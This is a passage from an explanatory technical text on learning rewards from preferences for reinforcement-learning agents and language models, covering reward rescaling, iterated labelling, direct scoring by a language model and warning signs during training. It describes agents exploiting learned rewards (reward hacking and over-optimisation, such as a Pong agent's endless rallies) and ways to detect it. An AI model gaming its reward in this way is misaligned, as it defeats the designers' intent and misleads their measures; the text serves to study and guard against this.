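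The designer should therefore return the learned reward to the same scale after every update. Ibarz and colleagues did this every 100,000 steps, giving their labelled clips a mean reward of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Their games ran as one continuous episode, so shifting the mean did no harm. Holding the scores of a few reference rollouts constant is safer for a mouse whose episode ends at the cheese, because shifting the mean would change how much the mouse gains by waiting.

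Christiano and colleagues preferred policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, because these methods cope well with a changing reward. They also adjusted the entropy bonus on the robotics tasks, since a method that limits each policy change may explore too little when the reward changes. PPO discards its rollouts after each round, so old rewards continue to affect training only through the critic and the running statistics. Algorithms that reuse old experience need to recalculate its rewards. Katkuri and colleagues' training loop does this for every stored step each time it refits the reward model.

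Old labels are harder to handle because after ten rounds of 200 labels each, only a tenth of the data describes what the agent does now. But discarding the rest could lead the reward model to stop penalizing earlier mistakes, and the agent could make them again. Drawing perhaps half of each training batch from recent labels is a reasonable compromise, though I know of no test of that proportion for these agents.

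Christiano and colleagues halved the labelling rate each time the number of training steps doubled. Each doubling then gets the same number of labels, so labels are most frequent early but continue throughout training. If an agent resumes training on a new reward, the designer should count steps from the switch, because the agent's behaviour may change fastest just after it.

Repeated updates also have diminishing returns. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds of labelling and training with a gold reward model as the judge. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised. Restarting discards any exploits learned in the previous round, so the policy would have to rediscover them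 under a better reward. However, restarting takes a lot of compute for an agent that needs 25 million steps per round.

Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and penalise exploits as they appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model periodically reads the policy's outputs and writes penalties for bad behaviour that the reward model seems to favour, and a judge then applies them to every output. In counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and gave better results on outside benchmarks. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the behaviours the method had found, so retraining alone had not solved the problem. These results are for text, and judging every rollout of a game-playing agent would take much more compute.

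### Doing without a reward model

If a program can check the outcome, the designer may not need a learned reward. Baldo and colleagues note that language-model training has moved towards checkable rewards because they withstand much longer optimisation. When no program can check the outcome, the language model can score behaviour directly.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues asked a language model to rate each summary from 1 to 10 and used the probabilities it gave to the ten possible ratings:

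$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

In direct scoring, the language model rates each summary, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If it gives 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1. The program then rescales the score to lie between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward. Human raters compared summaries from models trained with reinforcement learning against those from a baseline model that was only fine-tuned on example summaries. They preferred the trained model's summaries 74% of the time when the reward came from direct scoring, and 68% of the time when it came from a reward model trained on the same language model's preferences. When raters compared the two methods' summaries with each other, they preferred those from direct scoring 60% of the time.

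Lee, Phatale and colleagues offer two explanations. The reward model may lose some of the labeller's knowledge, and it may become outdated as the policy changes. The experiment can't separate them, because it didn't include a reward model that was updated during training.

Direct scoring queries the labeller for every output, which limits how large the labeller can be. In the same study, the largest labeller agreed with human preferences 78% of the time and the smallest 63%. A reward model needs its labels only once, so a designer can use a better labeller.

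For agents, scoring time depends mainly on how often the language model gives a score. The table shows estimates for the maze study's last 25 million steps, based on the five seconds per query that Ghosh and colleagues measured for Gemini 1.5 Pro and assuming episodes of 50 steps.

| Source of the reward | Queries | Time, one query after another |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score for every step | 25,000,000 | 4 years |
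| Direct score for every episode | 500,000 | 29 days |
| Reward model from 1,800 pairs, in both orders | 3,600 | 5 hours |
| The same, with five further rounds of labels | 21,600 | 30 hours |

Scoring every episode would take about seven hours with 100 queries running at once, and would cost about $1,000 at the price Whittingham paid for labels in the cat game. Direct scoring is therefore practical for some agents if one score at the end of a short episode is enough, but it is still impractical for rewards at every step.

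A language model that scores rollouts directly can't become outdated in the way a small network can, but the agent can still over-optimise by exploiting its mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* found over-optimisation with scores based on written criteria, without a reward model trained on preferences.

A designer can also train the policy directly on preferences. Luu and colleagues did this with a method called PLARE, which replaces the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with the log-probabilities the policy gives to the recorded actions. Leaving out the discount and a weight on the rejected segment, the predicted preference is

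$$P(1\succ2)=\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{t}\ln\pi(a^1_t\mid s^1_t)-\alpha\sum_{t}\ln\pi(a^2_t\mid s^2_t)\Big)$$

Here α is a constant that the designer chooses. Suppose each segment has two actions, α is 1, and the policy gives a probability of 50% to each action in the preferred segment and 40% to each in the other. The predicted probability of the preference is then 61%. Training increases it by making the actions in the preferred segment more likely and those in the other less likely, and it needs no reward model, critic or PPO.

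PLARE, which does not train a reward model, succeeded in 70% of attempts on average across four robot-arm tasks, compared with 62% for RL-VLM-F, which does. Luu and colleagues argue that errors in a reward model spread to the critic and then to the policy. But more than half of the total improvement came from opening a drawer, and the two methods performed almost equally at sweeping a puck. PLARE's labeller also saw three frames per segment, while RL-VLM-F was designed to compare single images, so the absence of a reward model may not explain the whole difference.

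PLARE still needs its ten hours of labelling, and it learns only from existing recordings. It can't score new actions, and it provides no number to combine with the environment reward. It doesn't avoid over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the gold score also fits language models trained directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

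A reward model is therefore most useful when an agent takes many steps, needs rewards along the way, and visits states too varied for a lookup table. The model can be trained on yes-or-no labels instead of comparisons. In ONI, these labels worked as well, and they are simpler to collect. But they give the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds, so comparisons are worth the extra work when such differences matter.

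A single score per state can also fail if the preferences form a cycle. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) trains a second network to score one observation relative to another. In a test with a cyclic order of states, agents learned from this relative reward but not from single scores.

### Warning signs during training

The learned reward rises both when the agent improves and when the agent finds a loophole, so a rising reward isn't enough to show improvement. High accuracy on old comparisons doesn't rule out a loophole either. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring did better on validation tasks, but this advantage often disappeared or reversed once a policy was trained on them.

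The designer needs a measure that the agent isn't training on. One option is to save some rollouts at the switch, regularly have the labeller compare them with new ones, and track the share that the new ones win alongside the two rewards. With 200 comparisons, that share has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

| Learned reward | New rollouts' share of wins | Environment reward | Likely explanation |
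|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises or stays at its maximum | The agent is improving |
| Rises | Falls | Falls or stays flat | The agent is exploiting the reward model |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The agent is exploiting the labeller, or the labels are correcting the environment reward |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | The agent isn't exploring, or the learned reward is too weak |

In the third case, someone has to watch the rollouts. A fall in environment reward is a bad sign if the learned reward is only meant to speed up training. But in the cat game, the robot found the fruit less often after the first round because it was sparing the cat, as intended.

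The environment reward is useful only where it can change, so the designer has to measure the corner-seeking mouse's reward in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked the correlation between a training reward and the true reward over a moving window. As a legal-reasoning model's training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, its true reward and the correlation both stayed near zero. A near-zero correlation gives an earlier warning than a fall in true performance, because it can appear while true performance is flat. But the correlation can also be near zero when both rewards have levelled off, so the designer should check that the training reward is still rising.

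Some checks need no new labels. If the designer has trained several reward models, growing disagreement among them about the agent's current rollouts suggests that the agent has moved beyond the labelled behaviour. This check misses any mistake the models may share. The designer can also plot episode length, which would have revealed the Pong agent's endless rallies.

When the signs suggest that the agent is exploiting the reward model, the designer should label preferences between some of the exploiting rollouts and ordinary ones, refit the reward model, and resume from a copy of the agent saved before the learned reward and the other measures diverged. Continuing with the current agent takes less compute, but that agent may now try almost nothing except the exploit.
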